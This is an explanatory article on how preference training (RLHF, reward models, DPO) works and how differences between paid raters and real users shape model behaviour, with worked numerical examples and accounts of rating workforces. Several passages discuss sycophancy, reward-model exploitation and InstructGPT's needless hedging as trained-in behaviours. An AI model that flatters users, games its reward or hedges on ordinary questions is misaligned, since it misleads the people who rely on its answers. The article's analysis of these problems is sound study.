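# How the distance between raters and users shapes what AI models learn from preference training

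## How does preference training turn ratings into behaviour?

Preference training uses people's judgements of a language model's answers to shape how it behaves. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text and picks up most of its knowledge. A pretrained model tends to reproduce whatever that text contained, good or bad. To turn it into an assistant, developers collect comparisons ("this answer is better than that one") and adjust the model to give more answers of the favoured kind. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most of the comparisons have come from raters, who are paid to make them. Raters are rarely the model's users, the people who later ask it for something and act on the answer.

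In an invented example, a woman looks after her 81-year-old father, who has started to get dizzy when he stands up. She asks a chatbot whether he can skip his evening blood pressure tablet for a few days. Some months earlier, in another country, a man working through a queue of rating tasks read a very similar question and two answers. Answer A, which was warm and brief, said that dizziness is a common side effect and that skipping a few doses to see whether it clears should be fine. Answer B asked which tablet it was, because stopping some of them suddenly can send blood pressure sharply up, and advised calling the pharmacist first. The man picked A, which was friendlier and answered the question. He is the rater and the woman is the user. Her father, who may fall, is an affected third party who took no part in the chat or the rating.

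Preference training uses raters' choices to shape the answers users see, in five steps. The model receives a prompt, it generates several candidate answers, a rater compares them, a reward model is trained to predict the rater's preferences, and the original model is optimised to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

### Prompt, candidate answers, comparison

Companies publish little about how they gather ratings. Nathan Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, calls it one of the most opaque parts of the process. One of the fullest accounts is therefore still a 2022 paper by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. It describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, which continued whatever text it received, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions.

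The prompts, or requests typed to the model, came mostly from customers trying out earlier versions on a web page. OpenAI took at most 200 from any one customer and filtered out personal details. Raters wrote some prompts themselves, because at first few people were sending GPT-3 prompts that looked like instructions. Raters also wrote good answers to the roughly 13,000 prompts in the first training set, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, produced the starting model for all the later training.

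The comparison data covered about 33,000 prompts. For each one, a rater ranked between four and nine answers, most of them written by the starting model. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. But raters can only rank the answers they are shown. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often better than the alternatives without being right in any absolute sense, and that sometimes every answer is wrong. If neither A nor B suggests measuring the father's blood pressure while he is standing, the rater's choice provides no information about whether that would have been good advice.

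OpenAI asked raters comparing answers to work out as best they could what the person who wrote the prompt had wanted, and to skip prompts that were too unclear. It also gave them written instructions on how to weigh things like truthfulness and harm. To save money, it collected only one rater's judgement for most comparisons. When several raters judge the same answers, the developer has to merge their verdicts, for instance by majority vote. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) counts this merging as a separate step in the pipeline.

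Some companies let raters say how strongly they prefer one answer to another. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale running from "A is far better" to "B is far better", with no option for a tie. To train the reward model, though, the developers kept only which answer the rater preferred, as is common, so a slight preference for A counted the same as a strong one.

Preference training asks raters to compare answers rather than write ideal ones, partly because judging is easier than writing. Most people can tell which of two poems is better even if they couldn't have written either. There is also often no single ideal answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey of the field, lists safety, politeness, tone and creativity among the properties that are hard to capture in one correct response.

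### The reward model

Nobody can rate every answer that a model gives during training, so developers train a second model to predict what raters would choose. OpenAI took a copy of its fine-tuned language model, removed the final layer that turns its calculations into words, and had it output one number instead. That number is the reward. To get from comparisons to numbers, developers usually rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

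P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here P is the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B to the same prompt, and r(A) and r(B) are the rewards, the scores that the reward model gives to each answer. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. The formula converts any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. It gives 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A is ahead by one point, 88% if A is ahead by two, and 95% if A is ahead by three.

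In training, the rater's choices are known and the scores are not, so the developer adjusts the reward model until the formula makes the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Suppose the model scores response A one point above response B. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the rater's actual choice, which is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. If the rater picked B, the training step moves the two scores closer together.

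Only differences between scores matter, because adding ten points to every answer's score leaves the formula's probabilities unchanged. A reward of zero therefore has no natural meaning, and OpenAI set the zero point by convention, at the average score of the answers its raters had written. A high reward means that raters would probably pick the answer over the others, which doesn't guarantee that it is good. The formula also has no term for the rater. It treats each choice as a noisy reading of one underlying score, whoever made it and under whatever conditions. If 73% of choices favour answer A, the scores are the same whether every rater wavers or a firm minority thinks A is dangerous.

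### Optimisation

In the last step, OpenAI trained the language model on about 31,000 prompts with no human ratings attached. The model wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. The scores were predictions of how raters would judge answers they never saw.

A prediction like that is only trustworthy for answers resembling the ones raters compared. Left to chase the score freely, the model could drift into odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for leaving the starting model. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization*, it keeps the model where the reward model is accurate and stops it collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. The quantity to maximise is

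average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model)

where β (beta) sets how heavily drifting counts. The divergence is the average, over the answers the model now gives, of the logarithm of their new probability divided by their old one. For any given prompt, this problem has an exact solution:

new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(r/β) / Z

The old probability is how often the starting model would have given that answer, r is the answer's reward, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one. The new probability is therefore proportional to the old one times exp(r/β). To prove this, the quantity to maximise can be rearranged into β log Z minus β times the divergence between the model in training and the distribution just given. A divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two match, so the quantity is largest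 when the model matches that distribution.

Suppose the starting model gives the careful answer B three times as often as the breezy answer A. The reward model scores A one point higher, which corresponds to raters choosing A 73% of the time. With β at 1, training multiplies the odds of A by e, and the two answers become about equally common. With β at 0.5, A becomes roughly two and a half times as common as B, and with β at 0.2, about fifty times as common. Real training runs only approximate this solution, but under a weak penalty, a moderate preference among raters can become something the model does nearly every time.

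Under this formula, training also cannot introduce an answer that the starting model would never give, because the answer's old probability is zero and zero times anything is zero. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, describes a model whose search queries were all malformed before supervised fine-tuning. Every attempt failed in the same way, so there was nothing worth rewarding and the reward stayed flat.

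Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the best model to express each answer's score in terms of the model's own probabilities. The score r equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one, plus a constant that cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and fits the language model directly to the raters' choices.

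Developers can then repeat the process with new comparisons of answers from the improved model. According to Lambert, ratings seem to work best when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one. Lambert notes that early versions of Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2 went through several stages of RLHF.

### The five parts of distance

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their raters were not the people who wrote the prompts, and that a rater might interpret a prompt differently from what its writer meant. Raters also could not see where an answer would be used. For a while OpenAI asked them to mark answers as "potentially harmful", but it dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how people would use the text.

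Distance means the ways a rater differs from the user. It has five parts, and the case of the dizzy father includes an example of each.

- Social group: the rater is 26 and has never cared for an ageing parent, while the user is 55 and does it every day.
- Knowledge of the user's situation: she can read the name on the packet, and he has one sentence to go on.
- Working conditions: he has a few minutes and a queue of further tasks, and she has the evening and can ask a follow-up question.
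- Stake: he earns the same whichever answer he picks, whereas she may end up driving her father to hospital.
- Time of judging: he decides before anybody has skipped a tablet, and by the end of the week she will know how it went.

These parts of the distance can vary separately. A retired nurse working as a rater would know more about blood pressure tablets than the daughter does, but still wouldn't know which packet is in the kitchen. If the daughter rated the answer as soon as it appeared, most of the distance would vanish, but she would still be judging it before seeing the consequences. Even closing the gap completely would leave out her father, because the distance is between rater and user, and he is neither.

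Some distance between raters and users may be useful. Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the answers. The worry is that this could encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. A separate rater has less reason to reward an answer for agreeing with the person who wrote the prompt.

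### Preference training in 2026

In the later stages of training, developers now use preference training alongside a method that needs no raters. The model is trained on tasks that a program can check, such as writing proofs or code, and the program supplies the reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes this as the method of choice for drawing out reasoning ability. Some developers use only this method for reinforcement learning. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every prompt in the training set had an unambiguous programmatic check, so the team could avoid a reward model whose noise might have overwhelmed the signal.

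More often, developers use ratings and automatic checks together. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes four reinforcement learning stages, the first three devoted almost entirely to checkable reasoning and the last a short RLHF phase for chat and style. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a single stage that mixes reward models with automatic checks and signals of task success. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject, describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer, such as when judging which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder. What to tell a worried daughter about her father's tablets is partly a question of this kind, so automatic checks alone can't settle it.

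Coyne still calls RLHF the dominant method for learning from human preferences. However, the ratings it uses may not come directly from people. *Rufus-Air* (2026) used an off-the-shelf open reward model for all the scoring, so no person rated any of the answers the model practised on at that stage.

The largest companies disclose little about their preference training. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that the company engages workers through data platforms for tasks including "preference selection". Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists human-preference data among the material used after pretraining for the Gemini 3 Pro family. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers reinforcement learning for reasoning and does not mention human ratings, but it is only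 a few sentences long, so the omission is weak evidence that OpenAI did not use them. AI judges, some using written marking guides, now supply part of the feedback that raters used to give, though Lambert says the size of that part is unknown for the latest models.

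## Who rates the models, and whose judgement are they asked to give?

One of the most detailed public descriptions of the people who rate a commercial model is an anonymous 2022 survey of the team that rated answers for InstructGPT. Its 19 respondents made up about half the team. Rating has since grown into an industry, and developers reveal little about who does it. It is also not obvious what raters are supposed to do. They might be guessing what the company would want, reporting what they know, or voting on behalf of everybody else, and whether their distance from users is a problem depends on which of these they are doing.

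### The raters of 2022

OpenAI found about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Ouyang and colleagues chose them with a four-part test. Candidates flagged text that might upset people and ranked answers by quality, and the researchers compared both sets of judgements with their own. Candidates also wrote replies to a few delicate prompts, which the researchers scored out of seven, and said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to spot sensitive speech about. OpenAI asked this last question because it wanted a team that could cover many groups between them but could not legally hire on demographic criteria. The cutoffs were soft, at about 75% agreement with the researchers and an average of six for the written replies.

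About three-quarters of the 19 people who answered the survey were under 35, and none was 65 or older. The largest national groups were Filipinos and Bangladeshis, at 22% (four people) each, followed by Americans at 17%. Nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their team of raters clearly did not represent everyone who would use the models or be affected by them. They had kept the team small so that researchers and raters could stay in close contact.

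The raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time, so this is a little under halfway from chance to full agreement. Researchers in an earlier project on summarising text agreed with one another at the same rate, which suggests that the task produces some disagreement whoever does the rating.

OpenAI also checked whether InstructGPT had merely learned the tastes of its 40 raters. It hired a second group from the same suppliers, without the screening test, and kept their ratings out of the training data. These held-out raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did, and agreed with one another slightly more often, 77% of the time. OpenAI also split the original raters into five groups and trained reward models on four of them to predict the choices of the fifth. The reward models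 were right 69.6% of the time for raters left out of their training data and 72.4% for those included in it.

This is decent evidence that InstructGPT had not been fitted to a few people's quirks, but much weaker evidence about what users prefer, because both groups came through the same agencies and neither had written the customers' prompts. GPT-3 was also a weak baseline, since it often failed to follow instructions at all and most people would prefer a model that follows them.

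Anthropic took a looser approach in the same year. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), the company first invited experienced US workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Roughly 20 of them produced about 80% of the data. The team reviewed how varied and sophisticated these workers' conversations were and kept the workers it liked. It eventually had around 30 regular workers, about half of them from Upwork. Together with a larger pool of occasional workers, they produced about 160,000 comparisons.

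Anthropic's workers invented their own requests, chatted with the model and chose between two answers at each turn. Because the same person wrote the prompts and rated the answers, raters didn't have to guess what a prompt meant. But a worker who invented a question about a father's dizziness didn't have the worry that a real user might have when asking it. For the data on harmful behaviour, workers tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful answer.

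Bai and colleagues told workers that lying isn't helpful, but mostly let them decide what counted as helpful or harmful. The researchers did not select workers for agreement. When they later judged about 320 of the comparisons, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. Workers often preferred answers with broken web links, although detailed instructions warned them to be very suspicious of links.

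The team also tried having workers review one another's conversations, but agreement between them was a poor measure of quality. Workers who raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores because their choices were harder, so a low score did not necessarily mean that a rater had been careless.

### The raters of 2026

In September 2026 the news site 404 Media published *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), a report based largely on leaked documents about a project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. Contractors read a user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation, summarise what they believe the user wants, then rate and critique a set of answers generated by ChatGPT. An instruction guide defines an excellent response as one that shows an understanding of the user's intent, helps accurately, and is clear, natural and "appropriately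 warm". OpenAI also uses the reviews to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and less likely to present itself as human.

Contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI runs the conversations through a filter meant to remove personal details, though it acknowledges that some get through. Contractors sometimes see a summary of the user's "memories" above the prompt, which covers what the person has used ChatGPT for and in some cases where they live. A contractor who received the question about the blood pressure tablet might learn that the user had been asking about home care for months, but still not learn which tablet it was. The summary narrows one part of the distance, knowledge of the user's situation, but it also reduces privacy, and some of the users had asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation private.

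None of the three stages includes asking the user whether the contractor understood the request. It is also unclear how OpenAI uses the scores. Cox describes contractors training ChatGPT, while Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) describes a review "for model evaluation". OpenAI might use the scores to train a reward model, to choose between model versions, or both. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models.

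Developers have also been hiring people with professional credentials. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the brokers that supply coders, legal experts, investment bankers and journalists to companies such as OpenAI and Meta. Some rate answers on top of a full-time job. Others have been laid off, can't find enough writing work, or have just finished an advanced degree and face a bad job market. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) also lists doctors and engineers, and reports that a civil rights attorney can now earn $400 an hour without a client.

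*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives one explanation for the shift. Chatbots trained on ordinary ratings had become good at sounding clever but were not reliable enough to be useful. In programming, automatic checks avoided this problem. No such check exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers began paying professionals to write detailed marking guides instead.

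Mercor began in 2023 as a recruitment platform that matched overseas engineers with technology companies. In November 2026 its chief executive, Foody, announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Foody, whose company sells specialised knowledge, argues that demand for it grows as models improve. TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* reports the company's figure of more than five million experts in its network, but only about 30,000 work on the platform in a typical week, according to 凤凰网. That is still several hundred times the size of the InstructGPT team. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) mentions agencies managing more than 10,000 contractors, some of whom lost their jobs for having AI do the work.

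One of Mercor's workers, whom the Chinese feature calls Katya, had lost her job in content marketing to automation. On her first project, several hundred people invented questions that users might ask, wrote ideal answers and listed the criteria that made them ideal. Managers never told her whose model she was training and referred only to "the client". They cancelled the project within days. On her second, she judged whether a chatbot had followed instructions and used a suitable tone in real conversations. Many of the users seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English.

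Outsiders have little evidence to check such accounts against. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent public collections. Professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models, and Lambert says it is unclear who these workers are and how their workplace affects their choices.

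### The users they stand in for

Even less public information is available about users. Cox puts ChatGPT's user base at more than 900 million people, but that number doesn't show their ages, languages or occupations. These users differ sharply from InstructGPT's. For most of that project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, which tilted the group towards people those employees knew. Over 96% of the data was in English. Only about 4% of the test prompts asked for advice, whereas by 2026 people were using ChatGPT as a therapist, a professional assistant or a friend.

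A proper comparison of raters and users would need the same facts about both groups, but the only public data are 19 survey responses from raters and a total number of users. Some mismatches are still safe to infer. Hundreds of millions of users must include many people over 65, an age group missing from the 2022 survey. We would need to test whether that changes a model's answers, and whether it is a defect depends on what the raters are there to do.

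### Three roles for a rater

Coyne, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the designers' judgement, providing evidence, and exercising authority. Developers rarely state which role they intend, although each calls for different people and different instructions.

A rater who extends the designers' judgement rates each answer as the designers would if they had time to read them all. The designers can overrule any rating they disagree with. The rater's distance from the user is then harmless, as long as the rater is close enough to the designers to copy their judgement well. If a company decides that its chatbot must always find out which medicine somebody means before discussing a missed dose, a 26-year-old who has never seen a blood pressure tablet can apply that rule perfectly. But if the designers have misunderstood the users, raters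 who follow them will repeat the misunderstanding thousands of times, and nobody in the process is authorised to correct it.

Coyne thinks the designers' judgement should sometimes prevail anyway. A company has a legitimate interest in how its own product talks, and if its staff make the decisions, it is clear who should answer for any harm. The drawback is that a handful of people may decide matters that affect everyone else.

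A rater who provides evidence, by contrast, can show that the designers are wrong. Some of this evidence concerns facts, such as whether a dose is safe. On factual questions, distance between rater and user does no harm if the rater knows enough to judge the answer. A pharmacist in Manila can judge a general claim about blood pressure tablets for a user in Manchester. Distance becomes a problem when the answer depends on something only the user can see, such as the name on the packet.

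Asking more raters doesn't necessarily fix this. The usual argument for pooling opinions is Condorcet's jury theorem, an 18th-century result about majority votes. If 11 raters judge independently and each has a 70% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 92% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 25% of the time, which is worse than asking one of them. That can happen when raters share a blind spot, such as assuming that the father takes a tablet he can safely stop. If all 11 assume this, their agreement makes the error look better supported.

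Coyne also draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people's social position affects what they can know. Outsiders often can't foresee how something will hurt a particular group, so variety in a pool of raters matters more than exact proportions. One person who has cared for an ageing parent might notice a danger that ten others miss. A majority vote would discard her observation, which defeats the purpose of recruiting her.

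Raters can also provide evidence about what a community believes, such as whether it would find a joke offensive. A pool that differs from the community is then a problem, as it would be in an opinion poll, unless the raters happen to know the community's views very well. If 60% of people find the joke offensive and 40% don't, the ratings should capture that split, but a majority vote would record only "offensive".

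In the third role, raters have authority. Their choices count because of who they are, as a legislature's vote counts even for people who think it was mistaken. Coyne argues that a lone contractor lacks this authority, but that a group can have it if its members are a random or representative selection of the public and the company has agreed to be bound by their decisions. Coyne calls such a group a "mini-legislature". An obvious objection is that raters can't have authority over a company that hires them and writes the questions. Coyne replies that governments also create independent agencies and then accept their decisions.

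Raters with this kind of authority need to resemble the population as a group, but an individual rater doesn't need to resemble the user whose prompt they are rating, any more than a juror needs to resemble the defendant. If the group doesn't resemble the population, it loses its claim to decide anything, however careful its members are. The population also includes people who never use the model, so the father might get a say here as well as his daughter.

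Coyne's recommendations for setting up the work follow from these differences.

| Role | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check the ratings | How to pool them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare them with the designers' answers or with other raters' | Majority verdict, treating dissent as noise |
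| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Look for agreement among raters | Majority verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about community views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Don't reward agreement with designers or other raters | Record how opinion divides |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to give this answer? | Don't reward agreement with designers or other raters | Majority rule by default, possibly with extra weight for some groups |

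Agreement between raters is the clearest example of a measure whose meaning changes from row to row. A rater who keeps disagreeing with the others may well be wrong if the task tests medical knowledge, but removing her from a representative sample means losing the views of the people she was chosen to represent.

### Which role did InstructGPT's raters have?

Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension, with good reason. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, since they wrote the instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. They also favoured raters who agreed with them. On this reading, the raters' youth and nationality were irrelevant, and the weak point was how well a few researchers at one company understood their customers.

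The designers' preferences did affect the model, sometimes in ways they hadn't intended. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the model hedged like this partly because they had told raters to reward humility.

But the project combined extension with the evidence role. Asking which cultural groups a candidate could speak for only makes sense if raters know things the researchers don't. OpenAI also asked raters to work out what each customer had wanted, which is a fact about the customer. Coyne allows this combination when the designers themselves want to follow an outside standard, in which case they should select raters for their ability to track it. If OpenAI wanted whatever the customer wanted, the best rater was the one who most accurately judged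 what customers wanted, and agreement with researchers was a doubtful way to find that person.

The instructions for judging the finished model were just as mixed. Raters had to decide whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, and Coyne points out that they couldn't tell whether to apply the company's standards, the public's or their own. For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested that raters ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. This asks raters to imagine themselves as users, which still leaves them at a distance from the real ones. Coyne suggests that such confusion may partly explain why raters agree so little. This is plausible, but showing it would take an experiment with clearer instructions.

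Coyne thinks Anthropic's 2022 project fits the evidence role better, because the company let workers interpret "helpful" for themselves and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. But the company also discussed difficult cases with the workers on Slack, which mixed its own views into the evidence it was collecting.

### Which role do Project Lily's contractors have?

The leak came after Coyne's paper, but the three roles fit Lily quite well. When a contractor summarises what a user wants, he provides evidence about that user. Distance does harm at this stage, because if he misreads the user, every score that follows will be affected. When he rates the answers under OpenAI's guide, he is mainly extending the company's judgement. Distance may even help here, since OpenAI wants less flattery and the contractor is not the person being flattered.

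The arrangement gives contractors no authority. OpenAI hires them and decides what an excellent answer is. A company that presented such ratings as the public's verdict would commit what Coyne calls misattribution. It would appear to have handed over some responsibility for the model's behaviour while keeping nearly all the control.

The two stages also need different checks. OpenAI can test whether a contractor follows its guide by comparing the contractor's scores with those of its own staff. Comparing their summaries would show only whether people other than the user interpret a prompt in the same way.

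Katya's work divides along similar lines. On her first project, she provided evidence about what good writing looks like, which she knew from her career. She could hardly extend the judgement of a client whose name she didn't know, except by following written instructions. On the second, she could see for herself whether a chatbot had obeyed a request, but learners in Kuala Lumpur would have been better placed to judge whether its tone met their community's expectations.

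Coyne advises using separate raters and procedures for separate qualities. For the dizzy father, pharmacists could judge whether an answer about the tablet is medically sound, and the company could decide how chatty it should be. A representative group might decide the more contested question of how readily a chatbot should help somebody change a relative's medication without a doctor. This would cost more than a single queue of comparisons, although Coyne cites research in which ratings of separate qualities worked better than overall ones. The developer would also have several scores for the same answer, so somebody would have to decide how much a warm tone should count against a missing warning. Coyne accepts that this decision raises the same question of whose judgement to use.

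## How does a difference between raters and users end up in the model?

Raters who do their job well can still push a model towards answers that most of its users would reject, when the mix of people in the rater pool differs from the mix among the users. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises high school students on getting into college. Most of the customers giving feedback are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less.

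Some invented numbers show how this works. A student asks how to choose a college. Answer A covers courses and campus life, and answer B adds a paragraph on financial aid. Affluent people prefer A with probability 0.6, because the extra paragraph wastes a little of their time. Low-income people prefer B with probability 0.95. If 90% of the raters are affluent, the share of choices that go to A is

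0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.545

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 54.5% preference for A corresponds to a reward gap of log(0.545/0.455), or 0.18. Optimisation then multiplies the model's starting odds of giving A rather than B by exp(0.18/β). With β at 0.1 and equal starting odds, the odds become about six to one, so the trained model gives A about 86% of the time. But if the users are split evenly between the two groups, they prefer B 67.5% of the time.

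The only thing wrong here was the mix of raters, and the outcome is very sensitive to that mix. The raters reported their preferences honestly, the reward model fitted those preferences exactly, and the optimiser met its objective.

| Affluent share of raters | Choices for A | Reward gap in A's favour | Trained model gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 0.41 | 98% |
| 90% | 54.5% | 0.18 | 86% |
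| 80% | 49% | −0.04 | 40% |
| 50% | 32.5% | −0.73 | under 0.1% |

When ratings are pooled, the reward model can't link the answers raters needed to their incomes, because it never receives the incomes. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such information "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rating but isn't an input to the reward model. If the student had written that her family couldn't afford the fees, the reward model could have learned to score answers to prompts like hers differently. So the mismatch between raters and users does the most damage when prompts leave out the circumstances that make people prefer different answers.

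Comparisons also don't record how much an answer matters. A low-income student who never hears about grants may not apply to a college she could have afforded, while an affluent student who reads the extra paragraph loses ten seconds. Both students' choices count equally. The 95% figure only measures how reliably low-income people choose B, and they might choose a readable font over an unreadable one just as reliably.

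Optimisation then amplifies a slight majority. Raising the affluent share of raters from 80% to 90% moves the raters' choices by 5.5 percentage points and the model's answers by about 46 points. If 51% of raters prefer one answer and nothing restrains the optimiser, the model gives that answer every time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes this extreme case as preference collapse.

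Amplification isn't always bad. With an evenly split pool, the model would almost always mention financial aid, even though a third of choices favour A. That seems fine given what the two groups stand to lose. Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty, which makes the model give answers in the same proportions as the preferences in the reward model. In tests on two small language models, it reduced the mismatch between answers and preferences by 29% and 41% compared with standard training. In the college example, it would lower A's share of answers from 86% to 54.5%. That is still far from what the users want, and a poor student would have a roughly even chance of hearing about grants.

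### Preference training as a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard preference learning, applied to raters with unseen differences, ranks answers in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count. In a Borda count, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it. When there are more than two candidate answers, the one with the best average chance of beating the others comes top.

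The reason is fairly simple if raters compare every pair equally often and data is unlimited. Fitting the reward model stops when, for each answer a, the wins it predicts match the wins that actually happened:

Σ 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))) = Σ (share of choices for a over b)

Both sums run over all rival answers b. The left side rises as r(a) rises, so an answer that wins more often must have a higher score. The right side contains only shares of choices, so even a strong preference can add at most one full vote.

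This ranking can differ from a ranking by average welfare. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of people, who assign these values to summaries of different lengths. The last row follows from putting these values into the Bradley-Terry formula.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
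| Likes detail | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes brevity | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average value | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Average share of comparisons won | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

Medium summaries have the lowest average value but narrowly win the Borda count. Someone who values one summary three points above another picks it 95% of the time, but a one-point lead is enough for 73%, so mild preferences count for nearly as much as strong ones. Despite the narrow margin, a model trained on these comparisons, with β at 0.1 and equal starting odds, would write medium summaries about 36% of the time. If it were trained on the average values instead, it would write them less than 2% of the time.

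The Borda ranking also depends on which answers raters see. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, raising a third answer's share of the comparison set from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, although nobody's preferences have changed. To see how common this is, they estimated how different groups valued the options in 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking in 306 of the questions, and the top choice in 136. This suggests that the problem also occurs outside contrived examples, although survey options aren't chatbot answers.

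Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, say that preference training fits a "mythical" user whose tastes best explain everybody's choices. They compare the best achievable average welfare with what real users get from a model that serves this mythical user. Suppose people choose the best possible answer over the worst 99.3% of the time, and each person supplies one comparison. Then for some populations, any training method falls short of the best average by a factor of about 2.5. RLHF has weaker guarantees, and when training must also keep the model near its starting point, its worst-case shortfall can grow exponentially as people's choices become more decisive. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of answers that no other allowed mix would beat in a vote, achieves the best possible guarantee. These are worst cases, so they don't show how far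 a typical chatbot falls short.

Average welfare isn't obviously the right target either. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a Borda count gives little weight to extreme preferences, which hurts the low-income students but could prevent harm if the people with the most extreme preferences want something dangerous. Raters who understand the rule can also get more of what they want by misreporting their views, a risk that *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists alongside the erasure of minority preferences.

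### Random error and shared error

Raters sometimes misread answers or click the wrong button. If 20% of the choices in the college example were coin flips, the pooled preference for A would shrink from 54.5% to 53.6%, but A would still come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that noise doesn't change the ranking by average welfare if it is independent and follows the same reasonably ordinary distribution for every answer. Differences in income don't meet that condition, because they affect reactions to the financial-aid paragraph much more than reactions to the rest of the answer.

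Collecting more data also reduces random error. With 1,000 independent comparisons, the measured preference for A would typically be off by about 1.6 percentage points from the rater pool's true figure of 54.5%, and with 100,000 by about 0.16. But the users' figure is 32.5%, so more data from the same pool makes the developer more confident in an estimate that is wrong for users.

Averaging raters' judgements doesn't remove an error they share, and optimisation pushes the model towards it. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) demonstrated this using chatbot answers that ended with signatures and 60 simulated raters who tended to favour women's names. The starting model signed with men's and women's names about equally often. After ordinary DPO, it gave women's names a probability of 0.96. Methods designed to handle disagreement between raters barely reduced this bias, because the raters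 shared it.

The same thing can happen with flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses prompts in which the user believes something false. Training makes the model agree more often if agreeable answers are overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones. Under weak optimisation, the effect depends on whether agreeable answers score higher on average than corrective ones. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters' choices, that difference in average score depends on the average log-odds that raters pick an agreeable answer over a corrective one.

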